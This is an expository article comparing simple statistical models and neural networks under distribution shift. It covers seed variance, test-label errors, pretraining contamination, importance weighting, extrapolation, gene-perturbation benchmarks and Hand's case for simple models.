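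Calibration, or how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy, makes the two networks harder to rank. Swin-L was better calibrated than ConvNeXt-XL on all four shifted sets but worse on ImageNet itself. Pinto and colleagues conclude that neither family is the clear winner. Their results come from one trained version of each network, so differences of a point or so may be due to chance.

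### Random seeds

A number called the seed determines a network's random starting weights and, usually, the random order of its training examples. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their seeds. The networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, with a mean of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, their mean accuracy was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

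"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well in-distribution but behave differently elsewhere. The training data do not determine which of these models results, so it depends on the random seed. Among copies of a network trained with different seeds, in-distribution accuracy barely predicted accuracy on corrupted images, so a developer could not have used ordinary test scores to pick the copies that handled corruption well. Pretraining reduced the problem for some corruptions but did not remove it. Among 30 copies of a larger pretrained network, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.8 percentage points on pixelated images and 1.9 on images with altered contrast.

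Models with few parameters can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a standard epidemic model. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, and the number of infected people I grows at the rate

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) × I

Here β is the rate of transmission and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only the difference β − 1/D. Infections grow at a rate of 0.3 a day if β is 0.5 and D is 5, or if β is 0.4 and D is 10. But the first pair of values implies that about 23% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 40%.

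The same problem appeared in 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Neighbouring variants are often so strongly correlated that an analyst can use one in place of another, and each model used a different selection. The models did about equally well on British test subjects but varied far more on others. A model's rank on the British subjects was almost unrelated to its rank on the others (rank correlation 0.135).

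Testing a single run favours neither side consistently, but reporting the best of several favours networks, because they give more distinct results to choose from. If a network's score has a standard deviation of 2.4 points between runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 3.4 points. For the difference between two ten-run averages, it is 1.1 points. Logistic regression with a fixed set of inputs normally has only one best fit, so changing the seed doesn't change the result. To treat the models alike, researchers can refit all of them on the same resampled versions of the training data, with a new seed each time for those that use one.

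### Choosing and updating models

An analyst who tries many settings and keeps the one that scores best on the shifted data has used those data for training. This favours models with many settings, usually networks. Researchers can prevent this by choosing settings on in-distribution data alone, or by giving every model the same small shifted sample, separate from the final test. The image benchmark DomainBed reports results separately for each way of choosing settings.

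A research field can also overfit to a popular collection of datasets. Hand warns that some methods will do well on such a collection by chance, and that the problem grows as more people use the collection. Newer methods benefit most, because their inventors could see which earlier methods had scored well. Testing on freshly collected data is the best protection.

If models are refitted on different schedules, the one that has seen more recent data has an advantage, so all models need the same cut-off date. That date must allow for the time it takes to learn the outcomes. Hand describes a British bank's two-year loans, where the outcomes of the first 5,000 were not all known until about the 40,000th customer was applying. A test that starts just after the training loans covers a period in which the bank could not yet have built the model. Stine met the same two-year delay with a model that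 predicted which job applicants would succeed. By the time the company used it, the economy, the applicants and the application form had all changed.

### Errors in the test labels

Wrong labels in a test set distort scores even when the model is right. Suppose a two-class test set has a fraction e of its labels flipped at random. A model with true accuracy a then appears to have accuracy

a × (1 − 2e) + e

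If 5% of the test labels are wrong, a model that is 90% accurate scores 86%, and one that is 80% accurate scores 77%. The better model still scores higher, but if only the shifted test set contains label errors, a model that is 90% accurate on both sets appears to lose 4 points because of the shift.

Real labelling errors are rarely random, which can favour flexible models. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that on average at least 3.3% of the labels are wrong in ten popular datasets of images, text and sound. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five crowdworkers checked each one. They confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 ImageNet images, and a majority agreed on a better label for 1,428 of those errors.

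Correcting or removing the label errors left the ranking of 34 ImageNet networks largely unchanged, but the ranking nearly reversed on just the 1,428 relabelled images. NASNet-large, which matched the original wrong labels most often, fell from first place to 29th, with 66% accuracy on the corrected labels. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last to first with 82%. The larger networks had probably learned some of the labellers' systematic mistakes. However, an algorithm that used a ResNet-50 had suggested the corrected labels, and this may have favoured similar networks such as ResNet-18.

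Northcutt and colleagues estimate that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 overall if the share of relabelled images rose from 2.9% to about 9%. That seems too low. ResNet-18 led by 8.7 points on these images. At a 9% share, that lead adds less than one point to its overall score, but ResNet-50 is about six points more accurate on ImageNet as a whole. By this arithmetic, the share would have to be roughly 40%. Label errors are thus more likely to distort comparisons between closely matched models or on very noisy data. A sensible control is to recheck a random sample of labels from both test sets, without showing the checkers any model's predictions.

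### Overlap between pretraining and test data

A pretrained model may have been trained on the test cases, which gives it an advantage over models trained only on the task's data. Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, examined Tabula-8B, a language model trained on about 4 million tables from the web. On one dataset, it predicted whether women were in the labour force with 99.6% accuracy, but all 753 test rows, including the answers, were in its training tables under slightly different column names. Gorla and Puduppully found some form of contamination in eight of the ten datasets on which the model was most accurate.

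Searching for identical rows does not catch every leaked answer. Another task was to predict the weekday of an exercise session from its date and other details. The sessions did not turn up in the training tables, but one of the dates appeared with its weekday in 844 unrelated records.

Gorla and Puduppully also built a control model from the same base as Tabula-8B, but trained it on general instructions and 10,000 examples of the answer format instead of the 4 million tables. They compared the two models on tasks that required placing a number in one of four ranges. Tabula-8B beat the control by 17.9 points on 12 stock and financial datasets, which are widely copied online, but the two were level on 14 other datasets.

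Developers who have the pretraining data can search them for test tables. *FlexTab* (2026), which describes a model pretrained on about 300,000 tables, reports a search that compared rows while ignoring headers and column order. It found 8 of the 158 test tables in the pretraining data. When the data are private, outsiders can test the model instead. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) describes multiple-choice quizzes that mix original rows with altered ones to see whether a language model does better than guessing. Test data collected after pretraining ended mostly avoid this overlap.

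### Whether pretraining should count

Even when the pretraining data doesn't overlap with the test data, pretraining gives a network information that a regression trained only on the task's data lacks. Researchers disagree about whether a fair comparison should remove this advantage.

The case for removing pretraining from the comparison is that the question concerns the class of model. A pretrained network differs from a regression in both its form and its data, so its success does not show which was responsible. In the image experiments by Shi and colleagues, the data seem to have mattered more, since the apparent advantage of networks trained on captioned images mostly disappeared once the researchers accounted for the training data. Broad pretraining also makes it unclear whether a "shifted" test set is still out-of-distribution for the network. A classical model can also share the benefit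 of pretraining if it uses the pretrained network's output as input.

The argument for counting pretraining is that users choose between tools, not classes of model. A clinic with 300 patients can download a pretrained network, and it doesn't benefit from knowing how the network would have done without pretraining. Learning from loosely related data is arguably part of what networks offer, since a regression on ten clinical measurements cannot use a million photographs. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) tested how closely related the data must be. Removing the 100 classes in the final task from a network's ImageNet pretraining, while keeping the number of images the same, lowered accuracy by about 3%. Replacing the photographs with a million computer-generated fractals lowered it by only about 4%.

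Both questions are legitimate, and a study can answer both by including a network trained from scratch and a pretrained one. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) similarly measures the effective robustness of pretrained models relative to models trained from scratch. For either question, the network should get no credit for gains that come from overlap between its pretraining data and the test set, because no network in real use has already seen the outcomes of future cases.

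### A protocol for one dataset

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) notes that relatively few studies have rigorously tested established models for tabular data under controlled shifts. The steps below would compare logistic regression, boosted trees and a neural network on a bank's two-year loans.

1. Choose the measures in advance, for example AUC, calibration intercept and slope, and log loss, which penalises confident wrong probabilities. Also decide how large a difference would matter to the bank, since even a small improvement can be worth a lot of money.
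2. Divide the loans made in 2013 at random into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for the in-distribution test. These loans have all ended by the end of 2015, so use the loans made in 2016, 2017 and 2018 as three shifted tests.
3. Give every model the same inputs, all known on the day of application. Fit each model's preprocessing on the training loans only, and keep incomplete records for all models.
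4. Try 100 settings for each model and choose the one with the lowest log loss on the validation loans. For logistic regression, include curved terms, interactions and different strengths of penalty among the settings. Record the best result after 10, 25, 50 and 100 trials, as well as the computing time.
5. Train the network from scratch, and add a tabular foundation model as a separate entry, with the training loans as its input table. Check whether its pretraining data contain any of the bank's loans. As a baseline, include a model that gives every applicant the 2013 default rate.
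6. Draw 20 random resamples of the training loans and refit every chosen model on each, with a new seed each time. Report the average and the spread. Repeat the exercise with 1,000 and 10,000 training loans.
7. Have staff who cannot see the predictions recheck 500 randomly chosen outcomes from each test set.
8. For each test year, report the in-distribution score, the shifted score and the difference between them. Do this first with frozen models, then with models refitted every January on all loans made at least two years earlier.
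9. Repeat everything with other starting years, since the three test years may share the same economic conditions.

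## Inputs unlike those in the training data

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs but not in their relation to the output. It does no lasting harm to a correctly specified model, which can represent that relation, but it can harm a misspecified one, because the best version of that model depends on which inputs occur. When new inputs lie outside the range of the training data, the prediction depends mostly on the form of the model.

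### Why misspecification matters

Maximum likelihood, the usual way of fitting classical models, chooses the parameters that make the observed outcomes most probable. Suppose the model is correctly specified and θ* are the true parameters. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, compares them with any other parameters θ at a single input x:

E[log p(Y|x; θ*)] − E[log p(Y|x; θ)] = KL(p(·|x; θ*) ‖ p(·|x; θ)) ≥ 0

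The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is never negative. The true parameters are therefore best at every x, and so for any mix of inputs. More training data bring the estimates closer to θ* whether or not the mix later changes.

No choice of parameters makes a misspecified model right everywhere, so the fitted model tends to be most accurate where training inputs are common. Suppose the truth is y = x², without noise, and the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The best straight line is y = x − 1/6, with a mean squared error of 0.0056. If all the new inputs lie between 0.8 and 1, the line's error rises to 0.0085. The best line for those inputs is y = 1.8x − 0.81, whose error is only about 0.00001. Collecting more training data spread evenly from 0 to 1 wouldn't help, because the best fit would still be the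 first line. Quadratic regression fits perfectly on both sets of inputs.

### Importance weighting

An analyst can make a misspecified model fit the new mix by giving more weight to training cases that resemble the new inputs. Let p(x) and q(x) be the densities of the training inputs and the new inputs, and let L(x) be the model's expected loss at x. Covariate shift leaves L(x) unchanged, so

E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)] = ∫ q(x) L(x) dx = ∫ p(x) [q(x)/p(x)] L(x) dx = E_P[w(X) ℓ(f(X), Y)]

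with w(x) = q(x)/p(x). The analyst therefore minimises the weighted training loss

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This requires inputs from the new population but not their outcomes. In the example, the weight is 5 for inputs between 0.8 and 1 and 0 elsewhere, and the weighted fit gives the second line.

Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) showed that, in large samples, this method's weights are best for a misspecified model and equal weights are best for a correctly specified one. In moderate samples, the best choice lies between the two because weighting increases variance.

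Large weights inflate variance because a few cases then dominate the fit. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, which *FOSSIL* (2025) traces to the design of surveys:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Suppose people under 25 took out 10 of the 1,000 loans in a lender's training data but make up half of its new applicants. Reweighting the training data to match the new applicants gives each of the 10 young borrowers a weight of 50 and each of the other 990 a weight of about 0.5. This reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 40.

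The problem grows quickly with the number of input variables. In large samples, the effective sample size n_eff is about n / E_P[w²]. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) shows that E_P[w²] also controls the variance of the weighted loss. If the means of ten independent, normally distributed inputs all move by one standard deviation, E_P[w²] is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so a million training cases have an effective size of about 45.

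Analysts therefore often reduce the differences between the weights. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes raising them to a power between 0 and 1, where 0 gives the ordinary fit and 1 the fully weighted one. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) instead averages fits across this range of powers. When the new mix of inputs is unknown, analysts can also use distributionally robust optimisation, which fits a model for the worst case in a set of possible distributions.

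Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that a correctly specified model needs no weights. Under some regularity conditions, and with enough data, no method that lacks outcomes from the new population can improve on plain maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Shimodaira had compared it only with other weighted fits, and only in the limit of infinite data. For linear regression with d independent inputs that have unit variance in training, the extra loss from estimating the coefficients is proportional to

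(‖α‖² + σ²d) / n

Here α is the shift in the inputs' means and σ² is their new variance. In the example with ten inputs, the shift raises the numerator from 10 to 20, so plain maximum likelihood needs only twice as many cases to be as accurate as before. Full weighting would waste nearly all of them.

The result reverses when the model is misspecified. Ge and colleagues show that plain maximum likelihood can then give the wrong parameters no matter how much data is available. Weighted likelihood still finds the best fit for the new population if the weights have an upper limit, and in at least one constructed case no method does substantially better.

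Ge and colleagues suggest that large modern models are flexible enough to be approximately well specified, which would favor neural networks. But their theorem assumes a single best fit and a sample that is large relative to the number of parameters. Neural networks generally have many equally good fits, and often more weights than training cases. Ge and colleagues also cite a proof that plain fitting is suboptimal for kernel methods, which are much more flexible than a regression. A flexible network may therefore avoid the bias of a straight line and still predict badly where training cases were rare.

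### Beyond the training range

Weighting cannot help where there are no training cases, because p(x) is zero there and the weight is undefined. Predictions there are extrapolations. For example, several models trained on y = x² for x between 0 and 1 might have to predict y at x = 3, where the true value is 9.

| Model | Prediction at x = 3 | What it does outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | about 2.8 | continues its overall slope of 1 |
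| Decision tree | about 1 | repeats the average of its last group |
| ReLU network | about 5 | continues its last slope of about 2 |
| Quadratic regression | 9 | continues the true curve |

Random forests and boosted trees behave like the single tree because they average or add predictions that are all constant outside the training range. They therefore cannot continue a rising trend over time. The units of the ReLU network output zero for negative sums and pass positive sums on unchanged, so its predictions consist of straight pieces. The table gives its predictions on the assumption that the last piece continues.

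The right form matters more here than simplicity. The line and the quadratic are both classical models with two or three parameters, but the line is the second worst of the four models and the quadratic is exact. The training data cannot confirm that a form is right beyond their range. If the true curve levelled off at x = 1, the training data would be the same, but the tree would be correct at x = 3 and the quadratic would be wrong by 8.

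Noise is another reason to avoid unnecessary terms. With 100 training cases and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the quadratic's prediction at x = 3 has a standard error of about 0.8. Cubic regression is also correctly specified, since its extra coefficient can be zero, but its standard error is about 8. The straight line has a standard error of only 0.09, but its prediction is wrong because it omits the squared term.

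### How neural networks extrapolate

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained ReLU networks on various functions and tested them outside the training range. Along any direction away from the origin, the predictions soon followed a straight line, with an R² always above 0.99. They proved this for idealised two-layer networks with infinitely many units, trained in infinitely small steps. In experiments, it also held for other depths, widths and learning rates. The networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

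The neural networks extrapolated linear functions well when the training inputs covered every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger if an input variable was constant or always had the same sign in training. Linear regression can recover a linear relation even when all the inputs are positive, as long as no input variable is constant or an exact linear combination of the others. It is therefore safer for extrapolation when the true relation is linear.

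A network's activation function, the rule each unit applies to the sum of its weighted inputs, also builds in an assumption about the form of the function being learned. Xu and colleagues found that networks with squaring units extrapolated quadratic functions well with two layers but not with four, because stacking the units produces higher powers.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found a different pattern for images and text. They trained networks on eight datasets and measured how easily a small classifier could tell each test set from the training data. The easier this was, the closer the networks' predictions came to a constant, which was usually near the best prediction possible without seeing the input. For a classifier, that prediction is the class frequencies in the training data.

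Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the later layers, which respond strongly to only a few patterns. Unfamiliar images match those patterns poorly, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the network. The output then depends mainly on the biases, which are constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. In trained networks, these add up to roughly the best constant prediction. The drift did not appear for some inputs, such as images deliberately altered to fool the network.

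The drift toward a constant prediction can be useful if that prediction is cautious. Kang and colleagues set a task in which a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 4 and abstaining scored 0. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess scores −3.5 on average. Networks trained to predict the score of each option abstained more often as the images became less like those in training. Ordinary classifiers almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in their training data.

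The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of unfamiliar input. Xu and colleagues moved inputs further and further out in a fixed direction. If a ReLU network has no biases, multiplying its input by ten also multiplies its output by ten, so predictions keep growing. Noisy or rotated images have pixel values of roughly the usual size but an unfamiliar pattern, and the later layers pass on little of that pattern. Kang and colleagues' theory also assumes that the overall size of the inputs is limited.

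In a credit model, an income ten times higher than any in the training data resembles the case that Xu and colleagues studied. An odd combination of ordinary values is more like the unfamiliar images that Kang and colleagues used, but they didn't test tabular data, so the drift may not occur there.

### Whether extra parameters help

Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, studied mathematically whether larger networks cope better with covariate shift. They start with ordinary linear regression. If the true relation is linear, its expected error on new inputs, leaving out the noise in the new outcomes, is

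σ² × d / (m − d − 1) × average of (rᵢ / λᵢ)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, d the number of inputs and m the number of training cases. Along the i-th principal direction of the training inputs, the training inputs have variance λᵢ and the new inputs have variance rᵢ. If the new inputs have ten times the variance in one direction out of ten and the same variance in the rest, the average of rᵢ/λᵢ is 1.9 and the error nearly doubles. The error grows most when a shift adds variance in directions where the training inputs hardly varied.

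Their main results concern random-feature models, which are networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random and fixed. Ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, fits the output weights. Once the model has more hidden units than training cases, adding units never increases the error on shifted data, provided there is no penalty and the overall scale of the inputs stays the same. It also never widens the gap between the errors on shifted and unshifted data if the shift favours directions in which the training inputs vary little.

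Without a penalty, enlarging a small model can increase its error, which peaks when there are about as many hidden units as training cases. Tuning the penalty on shifted data removes this peak, but tuning it on the original data does not when the shift is strong.

The theory also compares large random-feature models only with smaller ones, on a linear relation. If the model has infinitely many hidden units and the scale of the inputs doesn't change, its error equals that of a linear ridge regression with a suitable penalty. The results therefore favor a large network over a barely sufficient one, but not over a well-tuned linear model.

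### A test on unseen gene perturbations

Cell biology provides a practical test of how well models predict results for new inputs. Researchers can use CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to activate or suppress genes and then measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. There are too many combinations of genes to test them all, so several groups have built neural networks to predict the results of experiments that nobody has done.

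Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven such networks. Five of them (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) were pretrained on data from large numbers of single cells, while GEARS and CPA were not. In one experiment, they used data on 100 genes activated singly and 124 pairs activated together. They trained the networks on all the single genes and 62 of the pairs, then had them predict the effects of activating the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random splits.

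Their main baseline simply adds the two single-gene effects on a logarithmic scale:

predicted activity for A and B = activity with A + activity with B − activity with neither

The additive baseline uses no data on pairs, yet every network had a substantially larger error than it did on the 1,000 most active genes. The additive form is nearly right here, since only 5,035 of 124,000 measured responses, about 4%, departed clearly from it. The baseline cannot predict those departures, but no network predicted them better than a model that always predicts no change from untreated cells.

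A harder task was to predict the effect of suppressing a gene that was not perturbed in the training data. On three datasets, no network consistently predicted better than the average response to the training perturbations, or than a linear model that describes each gene by ten numbers. The best predictions came from a linear model that had learned its description of the perturbations from experiments on another type of cell, so relevant data helped more than a complex model did. When Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues put what scGPT and GEARS had learned about genes into the linear model, it predicted at least as well as those networks.

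Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues made the comparison fairly carefully, asking the networks' developers to review their code. However, they mostly used default settings, limited further training to three days and tested only four datasets, all of which they say came from cancer cell lines. They also compared scores on the new perturbations rather than how far scores fell from familiar perturbations to new ones, so the baselines were more robust only in that they scored as high or higher after the shift.

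Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also report that a simple baseline beat the leading networks. *Systema* reports that simple averages did about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten datasets.

The main objection is to the benchmarks' metrics. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* attributes the networks' poor results largely to them. Most genes barely respond to a given perturbation, so a model can get a low average error by predicting nearly the same response for every perturbation. *Diversity by Design* (2025) therefore gives more weight to informative genes in both training and evaluation.

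Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also measured the correlation between predicted and observed changes from untreated cells, with the same overall result. But Huber's group at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) noted in 2025 slides that systematic differences between treated and untreated cells inflate this correlation. If most perturbations stress cells in the same way, predicting the average response scores well on this measure too, without distinguishing one gene from another. Measuring changes from the average treated cell instead removes this advantage.

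The dispute continued in 2026, when *The Delta Gap* reported a correlation of 0.267 between predicted and observed changes for the training average and 0.076 for GEARS, though this kind of measure probably favours the average for the reason just given. In *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026), the ranking of pretrained networks on one dataset depended strongly on the metric. Evaluations can also overstate how well baselines perform. In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen predicted whether and how genes respond by taking each gene's most common outcome. This method was right 62% to 80% of the time on curated data but did far worse on the full data.

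*Where Simple Baselines Fail* argues against looking for an overall winner. Across nine datasets, simple baselines captured nearly all the predictable response in about 40% of evaluations. A network can show an advantage only in the other evaluations, so averaging over all perturbations can hide that advantage.

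## Changes in the relation between inputs and outcome

When the relation between inputs and outcome changes (concept shift), even a model that represented the old relation perfectly becomes wrong. The best-known argument that simple models are less affected comes from Hand (2006). Hand argues that complex models improve little on simple ones even before the data change, and that this small improvement is what the change is most likely to erase. The paper drew several published replies.

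### Hand's case for simple models

Hand begins with diminishing returns. Suppose an analyst predicts an outcome from d inputs, and all the variables have variance 1. Each input has correlation τ with the outcome, and each pair of inputs has correlation ρ. The best linear prediction then leaves this much variance unexplained:

V(d) = 1 − dτ² / [1 + (d − 1)ρ]

If τ and ρ are both 0.5, the first input explains 25% of the variance, the second adds about 8 percentage points and the third about 4. Each input is equally informative on its own, but the later ones mostly repeat information from the earlier ones.

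Hand sees the same pattern when models become more complex. He trained neural networks of increasing size to tell metal from rock in sonar data, and the smallest network brought by far the largest improvement. He also took ten datasets at random and compared linear discriminant analysis with the lowest error rate he could find in the literature. For each dataset he calculated the share of the attainable gain that the linear method achieved:

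(m₀ − m_L) / (m₀ − m_T)

Here m₀ is the error rate from always predicting the most common class, m_L is the linear method's error rate and m_T is the lowest published error rate. The share ranged from 85% to 100%. The table shows five of the ten datasets, with the ratio of the two methods' error rates added.

| Dataset | Error, most common class | Error, linear | Error, best published | Share of gain | Linear error ÷ best error |
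|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 76.0% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 91% | 5.9 |
| Satimage | 75.8% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 89% | 1.9 |
| Vehicle | 75.0% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 88% | 1.5 |
| Pima | 35.0% | 22.1% | 19.8% | 85% | 1.1 |
| Heart Cleveland | 56.0% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 100% | 1.0 |

One of the replies, *Elaboration on Two Points* (Holte, 2006), supports Hand with results for very small decision trees on 15 datasets. The first level of splits raised accuracy more than the second did on nine datasets, but less on four. On one of those four, the first level added 13.9 points and the second another 20.8, so stopping after the first level would have missed most of the gain.

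### The flat maximum effect

Hand's next point is that even the exact weights in a linear model often matter little. Take inputs with variance 1 and two weighted averages of them, v and w, whose weights are never negative and add up to 1. If rᵢⱼ is the correlation between inputs i and j, then

corr(v, w) ≥ Σᵢ Σⱼ vᵢ wⱼ rᵢⱼ

The right-hand side is the covariance of the two averages. Neither average can have a variance above 1, so dividing by their standard deviations can only increase the covariance, as long as it is positive. If v gives every input the same weight 1/d, the inequality becomes

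corr(v, w) ≥ the smallest value, over inputs k, of (1/d) Σᵢ rᵢₖ

If there are ten inputs and each pair has a correlation of 0.8, the bound is 0.82, so any choice of weights ranks cases much as a simple average does. Statisticians call this the flat maximum effect, because performance changes little around the best weights.

The effect offers some protection against concept shift. If many different weights work almost equally well, the old weights may still rank cases adequately after the best weights have changed. Hand connects the effect with the statistician Hoadley's advice not to let any one variable dominate a model, since that variable's relation to the outcome may change.

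But the guarantee is narrow. If the inputs have correlations of only 0.2, the bound falls to 0.28. The inequality also assumes that no input needs a negative weight, and it applies to the ranking of cases, not their predicted probabilities. Most importantly, it compares one linear score with another, so it doesn't show that a linear score is more robust than a neural network.

### Whether coarse structure lasts longer

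Hand argues that the broad features of a dataset are more likely to persist than its details. Complex models capture more of the details, so he expects them to lose more performance when conditions change. These changes include changes in how the outcome is defined. If a lender counts borrowers as defaulting after four months of arrears instead of three, the relation between inputs and default changes even though nobody behaves differently.

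Hand's main evidence is the British loan data mentioned earlier, which cover 92,258 customers between 1993 and 1997. He trained linear discriminant analysis and a decision tree on every second customer among the first 5,000, then tested both on the rest of that group and on later customers, up to the 60,000th. He weighted errors to make up for the rarity of bad loans. The tree did better at first, but its lead began to shrink around the 40,000th customer, when the bank would first have known enough outcomes to use either model.

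This is weak evidence for a general rule because it comes from one dataset and a single tree, not a neural network or a tree ensemble. Single trees are also unstable, so another training sample might have given a different result. Hand reports that the tree's lead faded, not that the linear model overtook it, so the linear model was more robust only in the sense that its performance fell less. The test also doesn't isolate concept shift, because the mix of customers may have changed too.

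In another reply, Jerome Friedman (2006), the statistician who developed gradient boosting, disputed Hand's reading of the ten datasets. On more than half of them, the linear method made at least 45% more errors than the best method, and on the segmentation data it made nearly six times as many. Friedman points out that if a machine that reads postcodes makes twice as many errors, misdirected mail costs the post office twice as much. He adds that error rates hide some of the advantage of flexible models. A classifier needs only to identify the most likely class to get a low error rate, so better probability estimates may not reduce it. Friedman also notes that picking the best published result biases this comparison towards the complex methods by an unknown amount.

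Friedman's more important objection concerns regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits the training data. Most modern methods have a setting that controls it, and at the strictest setting they make the same prediction for every case. An analyst who expects the data to change can therefore make a complex method behave more simply. Friedman sees no reason to expect that an older method's fixed form is a better way to simplify, unless the analyst knows how the data will change. He also warns that using cross-validation to choose the setting tends to give too little regularisation when the data are going to change, because it tests the model on data from the same period as the training data.

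In his reply, *Rejoinder*, Hand (2006) accepts that analysts should regularise more heavily if they expect change. But if they can't tell how much regularisation they need, he sees no reason to think a heavily regularised modern method will beat a simple one. He also suggests that the disagreement partly reflects differences between fields. Handwriting on envelopes changes slowly, so a sixfold reduction in errors may last, but in credit scoring a small shift could wipe out a reduction in the error rate from 0.1% to 0.01%.

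Stine complained that Hand gave too few examples of complex models failing. Hand replied that critics could object to any single example by saying that a more elaborate model, designed for that change, would have done better. His claim is about analysts who don't see the change coming and use standard tools. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the claim hard to test and leaves open how often details disappear faster than broad patterns.

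### When an unstable input still helps

A small example shows how much of a detail has to disappear before a model is better off without it. It simplifies a simulation by Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. Suppose

y = ax + sbz + noise

The effect of x is always a. The effect of z is b in the training data, where s = 1, but s may be different later. If x and z are independent and have variance 1, two linear regressions trained on plenty of data will have these expected squared errors after the change:

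- using x and z: noise variance + (1 − s)²b²
- using only x: noise variance + s²b²

The regression that uses z is better when s is above one half. If the effect of z weakens by 30%, z is still well worth including. If the effect disappears, including z increases the error. If it reverses, so that s = −1, including z makes the part of the error due to z four times as large. Machlanski and colleagues compared the cases s = 1 and s = −1, and the regression with all inputs did better when s = 1 and worse when s = −1.

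Showing that details are less stable than broad patterns is therefore not enough to support Hand's argument. In this example, a detail has to lose over half its effect before the simpler model predicts better. The problem also doesn't require a complex model, since both regressions are classical. It depends on whether the model relies on an input whose relation to the outcome changes.

### Shortcut features

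A shortcut feature predicts the outcome in the training data for a reason that may not hold elsewhere. An image classifier may learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them and then fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach. Flexible networks can find shortcuts that no analyst thought of, but a simple model also uses shortcuts if they are among its inputs.

*Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* (Al-Shakhshir, Kier and colleagues, 2026) used about a million calls to an American health system's medical imaging lines to predict which callers would hang up before reaching an agent. During 2023, the call centre merged queues, trained staff to cover several queues and changed its workflows. The share of callers who hung up fell from 8.7% in early 2023 to 2.8% in early 2024.

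Tree ensembles trained on calls from before these changes, with queue type, time and holiday status as inputs, had an AUC of only 0.32 to 0.38 in early 2024. This is worse than guessing, since the models tended to give higher risks to callers who stayed on the line than to those who hung up. Label shift can't explain this, because a uniform fall in the odds of hanging up would not have changed the ranking.

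The reversal came largely from changes in how often callers hung up in each queue. In the busiest queue, for women's imaging, the share who hung up fell from 13.9% to 0.5%, so a call to that line went from being a sign of high risk to a sign of low risk. In the next two busiest queues, the share rose from 1.6% to 4.9% and from 1.6% to 4.3%. The published counts show that these changes alone would have been enough to cause the reversal. Ranking the 2024 calls only by their queue's rate in early 2023 gives an AUC of about 0.31, excluding one queue that had no calls in that earlier period. A logistic regression with the queue as its only input would produce the same ranking, so a simpler model would not have avoided the problem.

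Performance improved much more when Al-Shakhshir and colleagues added inputs such as recent waiting times and the number of agents at work. Boosted trees trained on the same older calls then reached an AUC of 0.715 in 2024, presumably because people still hung up when waits were long. A random forest with those inputs reached only 0.549, so the method mattered as well. The best model, boosted trees trained after the first changes, scored 0.767, and a logistic regression with the added inputs scored 0.736.

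### Training methods meant to resist change

Several training methods are designed to make a model less dependent on unstable relations. Most of them need data from several environments, such as hospitals, regions or years. Let R_e(f) be the expected loss of model f in environment e. The usual approach, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the data and minimises the average loss. The alternatives are based on different assumptions about future environments.

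**Distributionally robust optimisation** minimises the worst loss instead of the average. With a known set of training environments, its objective is

minimise over f: max over e of R_e(f)

Suppose that in the example above, s is 1 in one environment and 0.6 in another, and that 90% of the training cases come from the first. ERM gives z a coefficient of 0.96b, close to the best value for the larger environment. Robust optimisation gives it 0.8b, which is equally far from the best value in each. This protects the model if the smaller environment becomes more common, but not if s moves far outside the range seen in training, unless the analyst included such values in the optimisation. If s could be anything from −1 to 1, the way to minimise the worst-case error would be to ignore z.

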